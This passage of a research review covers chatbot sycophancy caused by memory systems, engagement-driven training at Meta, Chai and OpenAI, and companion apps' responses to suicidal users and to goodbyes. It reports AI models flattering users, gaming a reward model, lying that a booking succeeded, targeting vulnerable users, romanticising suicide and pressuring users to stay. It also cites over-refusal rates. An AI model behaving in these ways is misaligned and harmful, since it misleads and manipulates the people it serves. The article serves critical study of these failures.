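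Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which keeps the user's misconception and discards the correction. Their tests of varied conversations with GPT-5.2 partly support this. On the moral dilemmas, when the assistant challenged the user instead of siding with them, the rate for Zep, which stores some of what the assistant said, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's rate hardly changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because the note now recorded that the user had changed their mind.

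But lost corrections can't be the whole explanation. When the assistant had sided with the user throughout, the transcript contained no corrections to lose. Yet the model changed its answer on only 15.5% of the dilemmas after reading the transcript, compared with 43.7% after reading Mem0's notes.

Some of the remaining gap comes from presentation. The researchers varied the content and the surrounding prompt separately. Under a minimal prompt, the rate on the moral dilemmas was 12.6% with the transcript and 27.7% with the notes. Putting the transcript into the prompt meant for memories raised its rate to 21.4%. The model apparently gave the same words more influence when they were presented as memories.

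Prose summaries of many lengths all produced less sycophancy than the extracted notes, and sycophancy didn't consistently rise or fall with summary length. The notes' brevity therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference.

These findings led to three repairs to Mem0, none of which changes the answering model's weights. A warning that memories may contain opinions cut the rate on the moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation when extracting memories cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with prose summaries cut it to 12.8%. The warning slightly lowered accuracy on a separate test of recall, while the other two repairs slightly raised it.

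Neither approach is ready for a product. When the extraction step included the assistant's side of the conversation, it often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, so the notes described a person with conflicting opinions. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. Still, both approaches show that a memory can be about as good at recall without making the model nearly as sycophantic.

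### How far the weights decide

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an average effect of 6.97 points for a matched profile, with a range from +0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. All 14 models received the same profiles, so the weights appear to determine how much memory matters.

Comparing the effect of profiles across models is complicated because their rates of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Suppose a profile raises one model's rate from 0.2% to 0.5% and another's from 30% to 51%. The increases are 0.3 and 21 percentage points, but in both cases the odds of agreement become roughly two and a half times as high. The increase in percentage points is what matters to users, because it measures how many more bad answers they get. But differences in that increase between models can reflect how agreeable the models already were, rather than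 how strongly each responds to profiles.

Starting points can't explain everything, however. In the study by Jain and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 5.1 began at 36% and 41%, with plenty of room to move in either direction. The memory profile raised the first by 33 points and had no detectable effect on the second. (This comparison has a flaw of its own, since each model seems to have written the profiles it then used. The researchers suspect that Llama 4 Scout may simply be bad at writing them.)

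The model's weights matter a great deal, but in the table of moral dilemmas, neither the model nor the memory system clearly has the larger effect. Changing the memory system while keeping the same model changes the sycophancy rate by 24 to 38 points, and changing the model while keeping the same memory system changes it by 16 to 39 points. We also can't predict a model's response to notes from its response to transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected by transcripts, but with Mem0 it did about as badly as GPT-5.2.

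A model that resists sycophancy in one test may not resist it in another. In the Meta experiment, none of the 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved by more than 21.4 points. With Mem0's notes, Sonnet 4.6's rate was 38.6 points higher than with the transcript. The subjects and baselines differ, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but they are a reason to doubt that the tiny effect on Claude 4.6 Opus would hold for every kind of memory. If it did, training a resistant model would be almost a complete remedy for sycophancy, and the design of the memory would hardly matter.

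These measurements show the same kind of interaction as the invented example of models A and B. Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to the memory layer because it raised sycophancy in every model family. Someone who saw only the range in the Meta experiment might attribute it to the weights. A company can't rely on either explanation, so it has to test the combination of model and memory layer that it sells, and test again whenever it replaces the model or rewrites the memory layer.

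### What the tests leave out, and what memory is good for

These rates describe only the models' answers, and none of the experiments followed people to see whether the extra agreement changed a belief, a decision or a friendship. The study by Jain and colleagues used conversations from real students, who also rated some of the models' answers, but it did not measure how the answers affected them, and the dilemmas in its agreement test came from strangers on Reddit. The other experiments used only invented people. Human raters found most of the science and medical conversations of Bensal and colleagues at least partly realistic, but at least one of four raters called a conversation "very realistic" in only 38% of cases, compared with 96% for real chats.

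Each test also scored single answers, but a false belief probably takes many exchanges to become entrenched. Over weeks, the effect could grow, or the user could get bored of a chatbot that always agrees. Language models used as graders also made mistakes. In the study of the Reddit dilemmas, the grader disagreed with the human majority almost one time in five. Such errors would bias the results if they differed between conditions, for instance if the grader mistook a warmer, more personal answer for approval.

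Jain and colleagues note that they had to build their own memory system because the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't give outside developers access to theirs, and that a commercial version may be more sophisticated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often the problem occurs in use, so the 6.97-point figure can't be converted into a number of misled users.

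Memory can also help a model by giving it a user's correct views, though these tests focus less on this benefit. When the simulated user held the correct view, the notes moved GPT-5.2 from a wrong answer to the right one on 38% to 43% of the science and medical questions it had missed. With the transcript, the figure was 40%. The figures for the moral dilemmas were higher, but they rest on very few questions because the model had already got about 95% right.

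Memory can make a chatbot's everyday advice more useful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that remembers that an exhausted user avoids coffee, and suggests tea or a walk instead of giving generic advice. They also found that harmless memories made models more likely to answer harmful requests, by amounts that varied with the model and the memory design.

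Stored context can also protect people. Someone who asks which painkiller to take should get a safer answer if the chatbot has stored the fact that they take a blood thinner. A question about finding a new home for a dog may be a warning sign if the user talked last month about wanting to die. Without memory, a model can't connect the two in a new chat, even if it was trained well to respond to a crisis. A test of this benefit would need messages that look harmless alone but alarming in light of earlier conversations. The sycophancy tests weren't designed to measure it, so a chatbot that does better on them without memory isn't necessarily safer.

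## Training and testing for engagement

Memory affects an answer only while the stored text is in the model's input. A company's goals for its product can have a more lasting effect, because they can determine which weights the product runs on. Engagement optimization means choosing or training a chatbot based on how often people use it, how long they stay or how they rate it in the moment.

A company selects for engagement by running an A/B test and releasing whichever version scores higher. The versions can differ in a button, a system prompt or the model's weights. The test doesn't show whether people stayed longer because the winning version was more useful, more flattering or just faster.

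In training, the company uses ratings or return visits as a reward signal to change the model's weights. This can produce behaviour that nobody at the company thought of or would have approved, whereas selection is limited to versions that somebody has built.

### Picking the answer that keeps people talking

A chatbot app can also select for engagement within a single reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes this method at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the language model generated several possible answers, usually four. A second, much smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai trained the scorer on past conversations, for example by counting an answer as engaging if the user kept writing after it. Adding the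 scorer changed the product's design but not the language model's weights, and it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%.

Chai then compared three scorers over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
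| The user won't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scorer that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures had margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Perhaps people ask for a different answer when the first one is bad, and they come back to a chatbot that gives fewer bad answers even if they don't chat for longer each time.

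Chai also ran a small version of the four-way comparison of models and features. Replacing its model with Pygmalion, a differently trained version of the same base model, lengthened conversations by 16.4%. Adding the scorer to the original model lengthened them by 36.9%, and doing both lengthened them by 54.3%. Because the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, we can say the scorer contributed more than the change of model. That finding applies only to these two closely related models, and to conversation length rather than harm.

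A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest". It instead uses the average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. But time spent is also a measure of use, and it doesn't distinguish an evening the user enjoyed from one they regretted.

### How a product goal gets into the weights

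Meta has published an experiment that shows the training route unusually clearly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping everything else the same, including the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Finally, they randomly assigned users to the three versions.

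The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no reward for them, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Even the larger gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The tone became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The starting model, the product and the rest of the training were the same, so, apart from chance, the choice of reward caused the differences in behaviour. The aggressive version's tendency to gush was in its weights, but it got there because a product team chose to reward hearts. Someone who had only the finished version might reasonably have blamed the weights.

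The reward for liked answers also taught the model to end conversations, which the team didn't want. A reward for long sessions would encourage the opposite. People often leave a heart when they are finishing a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

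Training and selection usually work together. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper openly gives the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Each round of development went roughly as follows:

- Annotators read conversations with the characters and ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were.
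- A reward model learned to give each answer a score, r, from these rankings.
- Smaller models learned to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.
- The team used these scores to choose examples for training, and used the reward model again in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- The team ran a week-long A/B test of the new model against the old one.

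The rankings become scores through a standard formula:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, people should prefer A half the time, and if A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula does not include the reason for the preference, so if annotators prefer flattery in some situation, the reward model learns to score flattery highly there.

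Breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged over all users in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. Depth alone could mislead because it can rise when light users stop engaging. Of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

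The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate, but depth among real users fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model rather than to engage users, partly, it seems, by using far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Selection caught this error, but it could catch only errors where training failed to increase engagement. If a model increased engagement by making people dependent on it, it would have passed the same test.

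### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's selection process failed to catch a training error. The company released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, describes answers that flattered users, but also ones that validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

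The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, involving fresher data, memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreement, so the new signal probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

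Training can make a model more flattering even if nobody wants flattery. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main reward gives a polite correction 0.8 and an agreeable answer 0.7, while predicted user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings count for a tenth of the total, the correction scores 0.75 and the agreeable answer 0.72. If ratings count for a fifth, the correction scores 0.70 and the agreeable answer 0.74. Training then makes agreement more likely whenever this choice comes up, though neither reward has changed and the main one is still higher for the correction.

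Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

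The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers at least judged the behaviour by a different standard.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it intervened by changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Over the following week it also announced changes to how it trains and approves models. Each remedy addressed a different possible source of the fault.

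OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, which altered the model's input but not its weights. If the change worked, the sycophancy depended partly on the instructions. Even so, the old instructions didn't necessarily cause it, since a prompt can restrain a tendency that came from training.

OpenAI replaced the weights in the rollback a day after changing the prompt, which suggests that it thought the new instructions were not enough and that the problem was in the trained model. But the rollback undid the whole update at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings and how much from the other changes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect on sycophancy.

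OpenAI's changes to its procedures imply that the fault lay earlier, in the company's own choices. It committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy in its reviews. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collects and uses ratings.

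These diagnoses are compatible. The choice of reward changed the weights, which changed the answers, and the approval process let the result through. The company could have intervened at any of these points. OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy from before or after either fix, so how much each one helped is unknown.

### Whether raters really prefer agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people rate agreement above correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

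| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. This counts against the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery.

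The datasets differ when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters may not fully explain these results. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to a thumbs button, since its raters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. A company that relies on such ratings may therefore be collecting data that favors unwarranted agreement more than ratings from annotators paid to consider a range of values would. Choosing which ratings to collect is a product decision, made before any training begins.

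The team didn't train a model on these preferences, so we can't infer from the gaps how sycophantic such a model would become. It did run a training experiment on another source of rewards. Companies often have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a short description of a good answer. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, and asked a model to write a rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the model's rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

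For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a rubric that stressed the value and another with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages on average and the second with 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. A copy trained with a neutral grader scored 37.89%, so about two thirds of the average difference came from the rubrics that stressed the values. The rest came from the opposite rubrics, which made the model a little more willing to disagree.

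The effect is smaller than the 6.97 points that a matching user profile added in the same team's personalization experiment, although that experiment used other, mostly much larger models. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had chosen the 20 values to provoke the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as one for realistic expectations, reduced it. Whether a kind-sounding goal produces a model that flatters therefore depends on what the rubric rewards, and someone who checked only the name of the value might not notice the problem.

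### When only a few users reward bad answers

Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged them.

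Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This is the best strategy for a model trained only to get good ratings. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, so the model could learn from other cues.

An A/B test would miss this harm and count it as user satisfaction, because the harmed users are too few to move the average much and they give the harmful answers a thumbs-up. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed it. After training with 2% of such users, the model scored about the same on these tests as it had before.

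Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful answers, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in one setting it made the manipulation subtler. In that setting, a booking tool kept failing, and the chatbot had learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk them out of travelling.

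Unlike real products, the experiments used simulated users and conversations of only one or two turns. Most used a small model, though models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Ratings were usually the only reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine them with other signals that should limit such behaviour. No one knows what share of real users would reward an answer that harms them, but the experiments show that the share doesn't have to be large for a model to learn the behaviour.

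It suggests another way for memory and weights to interact. A stored note that a user "relies on the chatbot for all major decisions" could be the cue that such a model has learned to respond to. Without the note, the model might give that user the same sound advice it gives everyone else. Deleting the note would protect the user but leave the learned behavior in the weights.

### A liked answer, a long session and a benefited user

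Suppose someone writes to a chatbot at midnight about a quarrel with a sister. The chatbot agrees that the sister is impossible, and the user reacts with a heart. They talk until two, which counts as a long session. Whether the user benefited depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the sisters make up and whether the user is rested enough for work the next day. A better answer might have been slightly unwelcome and ended the conversation within ten minutes.

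Engagement does carry some information about benefit, however. People generally stop using things that don't work, and a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means that something went wrong. Among new users of Meta AI, Han and colleagues found that a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. (This is a correlation. People who come for companionship may both leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the quality of the answers.)

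The engagement programme at Meta also fixed problems that any user would want fixed. Nie and colleagues noticed in conversations with real users that the model was answering Hindi speakers in English. They retrained it, and the failure rate on a set of hard test cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. Across versions, the share of user messages that the model refused for no good reason fell from over 20% to under 5%. Meta might have taken longer to discover either problem if it had ignored how people used its chatbot.

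Chai's data support the same conclusion. Irvine and colleagues tested scorers trained on users' one-to-four-star ratings. A scorer that predicted whether an answer would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, compared with 1.2% for one that predicted four stars. Most of the gain seems to have come from avoiding bad answers, which is also good for users.

But in these cases the company and the user want the same thing. Once the obvious failures are fixed, further gains have to come from elsewhere, and the signals become less trustworthy. The reward model for hearts sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. In a crisis, the answer a user least wants to hear may be the one that protects them. Return visits are also ambiguous, because a user may leave once a chatbot has helped them through a lonely period,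 or keep returning for years because it has made their loneliness worse.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep users from leaving. Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models are similar enough for customers to switch easily, so companies will use personal data to make leaving harder. Bogen worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. She points out that engagement still largely determines how social media platforms rank posts, despite years of research on alternatives. Her essay argues from incentives and doesn't include internal evidence of what chatbot companies measure. The Meta papers supply some for one company. Nie and colleagues describe the AI characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the primary indicators of success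 in every A/B test were breadth and depth of engagement.

Meta's team says that it screens characters, messages and answers with safety classifiers, and that a new model must pass both automated tests and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave before release. This should stop plainly dangerous answers, but a classifier that judges one answer at a time is unlikely to detect that someone is becoming dependent. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" addresses the problem more directly, but its effect depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Han and colleagues, for example, list retention and engagement among their "long-term satisfaction metrics". A company could honour such a promise either by asking people after three months whether the chatbot had done them any good or by counting how many were still using it.

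## Companion framing, goodbyes and notifications

Users have more reason to come back to a chatbot if they think of it as a friend. Companion framing means presenting a chatbot as a friend, partner or carer through its name, persona, interface and marketing. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined how five popular apps do this: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and annotated recordings of what appeared on the screen. Their findings illustrate the main parts of companion framing:

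- A persona gives the chatbot a name, a character and a history. Each character in Paradot has an age, a job and a home city.
- An avatar gives it a body. Replika shows an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate.
- Marketing tells people what to expect. HiWaifu's app store description offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".
- A relationship status records how close the user and the character have supposedly become. Linky, Paradot and Replika all have levels, which users raise through certain actions and which unlock features such as more "intimacy".
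- Paid intimacy attaches a price to closeness. Paradot advertises a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion to people who pay, and Replika puts the companion's avatar behind its subscription offers.

A company can put the persona and the relationship level into the system prompt, where they affect the model's output, but the avatar and the app store description affect only the user. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 features that made a character seem human, such as claims to have feelings or to have gone for a walk. They found 67 in the interface and 84 in model-generated text, and couldn't assign the other 20 to either. Replacing the model wouldn't remove the 67 interface features. The 84 in the text don't necessarily come from the model's weights, because a persona in the system prompt may have called for them.

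Users can also supply the companion framing themselves. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Six named a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, as their platform. One woman used Claude and Gemini, neither of which was sold to her as a romantic companion. She traced the start of her relationship to an essay the chatbot had written for her, which ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, and it replied by asking whether she would be willing. Her earlier messages may have encouraged this.

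### Six products in a simulated crisis

How a chatbot handles a suicidal user is a severe test of companion framing. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two companion apps with four general assistants. The team, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, devised six characters, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. A language model played each character, sometimes with suicidal thoughts and sometimes with a suicide plan. Every conversation ran for 20 turns in the product's public interface, so the results include the effects of any system prompt and filters.

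Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, agreeing that others would be better off without them, or taking the place of professional care. Each row of the table covers 120 conversations and shows the share with at least five instances of these behaviours. The last column covers only users with a plan and adds up the average number of instances of the three most serious behaviours: romanticising suicide, encouraging it and giving information about methods.

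| Product | Sold as | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Gravest behaviours per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% | 4.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% | 3.7 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% | 6.2 |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% | 0.9 |
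| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% | 0.3 |

A product can fail often without being sold as a companion. Grok is a general assistant, yet it did slightly worse than Replika on the main measure. Without Grok, the results would suggest that companion framing causes the harm. Grok's failure rate was 65% when users had thoughts of suicide and 100% when they had a plan, whereas GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. The general assistants differ from one another by more than 70 points.

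The last column separates Grok from the companion apps much more clearly. When users had a plan, about two thirds of Grok's harmful instances involved taking the place of professional care or other people. The companion apps showed the most serious behaviours roughly three to five times as often as Grok. A count of five or more instances hides this difference because it treats all nine behaviours alike.

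The three Character.AI personas allow a cleaner comparison because they run on the same model, PipQueak 2. Changing the persona moved the main rate by only 7.5 points, and some of that could be chance, with 120 conversations per persona. The persona had a larger effect on the kind of harm. With users who had thoughts of suicide but no plan, the bully shamed them 4.6 times per conversation and the friend almost never did. But the friend had the worst score of all for the gravest behaviours, so a kind persona did not protect users, and may even have made things worse if playing a supportive role led the model to support whatever the user proposed.

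This comparison still doesn't test companion framing itself, since all three personas are characters in the same companion app. A proper test would run PipQueak 2 as an assistant without a persona and GPT-5.5 with the instructions for "Best Friend". Outside developers could try the GPT-5.5 part by writing a similar persona, but the PipQueak 2 part probably needs Character.AI's cooperation.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot determine whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. They also call the harm in companion apps "structural". The data support that description if it means that the harm appeared with every persona and at both stages, but not if it means that the companion design produced the harm.

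Recognising the risk was not enough to prevent harmful replies. The judge found that Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, nearly the same share in which it did sustained harm. The products differed more clearly in how often they directed users to help. When users had thoughts of suicide, the companion apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations and the general assistants in 82.9%. When users had a suicide plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

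A filter that displays a helpline could improve those figures, but its effect may depend on when it interrupts and what the chatbot does next. In one Character.AI conversation about a plan, a filter interrupted only at the eighteenth turn, and the chatbot then continued as before.

No real user took part, so the rates don't estimate how many people come to harm. The characters also wrote in a Singaporean setting, with some Singlish, which models trained mainly on American or European text may handle less well. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review didn't cover whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 might also judge OpenAI's models leniently, although that wouldn't explain Claude's low rate.

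### How chatbots respond to goodbye

A more ordinary test of companion framing comes when the user wants to stop. People can close the app without saying goodbye to a chatbot, but some say it anyway. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a companion app for well-being. In one of their earlier studies, in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week, the figure was 11.8%.

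The share rose above half in the longest conversations. Some of that rise may be an artefact of searching whole conversations, since longer ones have more places for such a phrase to appear. Still, the software can detect from a goodbye that the user is about to leave, which it can't do when the user just closes the app.

The researchers then audited six apps, sending 200 goodbyes to each. Their paper describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", which is true only of the apps' side. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list. Two people coded each reply for six tactics:

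- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss;
- implying that the user's departure will hurt the chatbot;
- pressing the user to answer a question;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- holding the user back, for example by describing a grip on their arm.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in 200 replies. The researchers chose it as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit.

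The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. We can't tell from the audit whether replies to people who have used an app for months are better or worse.

### What the tactics do to users

De Freitas and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,300 American adults in total, to test whether the tactics work. In the main one, 1,161 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six prepared lines. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

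| Jessie's answer | Wording | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Something to miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Holding back | A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
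| Hurt feelings | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 14 times. In this experiment, people shown the line about one more thing sent about 16 times as many messages, wrote 7 times as many words and stayed 6 times as long.

This is one of the cleanest tests of chatbot design because it varied only one line. Apart from chance differences, the model, the persona and the preceding 15 minutes were the same for everyone.

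The plain goodbye is an imperfect comparison, however, because it closes the conversation, while most of the other lines give the user something to answer. An ordinary question such as "What are you up to tonight?" would probably have kept some people talking too. Adding it as a seventh condition would have separated the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of asking a question. Participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, and people who had decided to leave might respond differently.

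Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the line about one more thing. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, which suggests short, irritated replies. These explanations are less certain than the main result because the experiment controlled which line participants saw but not how they felt.

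Politeness also seems to have kept many people typing after they had decided to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a tactic. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% answered politely, some reassuring Jessie or offering to talk later. One was blunter and told Jessie that it was going to stop existing.

The most effective line kept people for about 80 seconds after a single goodbye, a small loss of time against their stated wishes. The experiment didn't follow anyone past the first day, so it doesn't show whether regular users would learn to ignore the tactic or lose more time each evening as they grew attached.

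These tactics may also hurt the company. In the final experiment, they made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive lines had the worst effects. A company that measured only session length would miss these effects, at least until users left. The line about one more thing is more worrying from the user's point of view, because it held people longest and only 4.1% of those who replied to it reacted negatively.

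### Where the tactics come from

The experiment shows the effects of Jessie's lines, but the researchers wrote those lines into the software themselves. Nobody outside the companies knows how such replies arise in the commercial apps.

A chatbot may plead with users to stay because a designer asked for it, for instance with an instruction to keep the user talking. The model may also have picked up such pleas from human writing, in which friends protest when someone leaves early and lovers beg each other to stay. Or training may have rewarded the pleas because users kept writing afterwards.

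On Character.AI, a character's behavior may also come from other users, because users create the characters. One woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker had a relationship with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. The character became possessive and threatened to kill himself when she wanted to break up. The idea for the threat may have come from the novelist, the user who adapted the book, or the model's training. The company didn't write the character's story, but it ran the platform and chose the model and the filters that let the threat through.

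De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that a company's intentions shape these replies. It is some evidence, but Flourish may differ from the other apps in its model as well as its purpose. Chai's results are also hard to explain by incentives alone. As an earlier section explained, Chai has described choosing replies by whether users would keep writing after them, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. It may have changed its methods since publishing them in 2023. Even so, one can't infer the source of an app's reply to a goodbye from how the company makes money.

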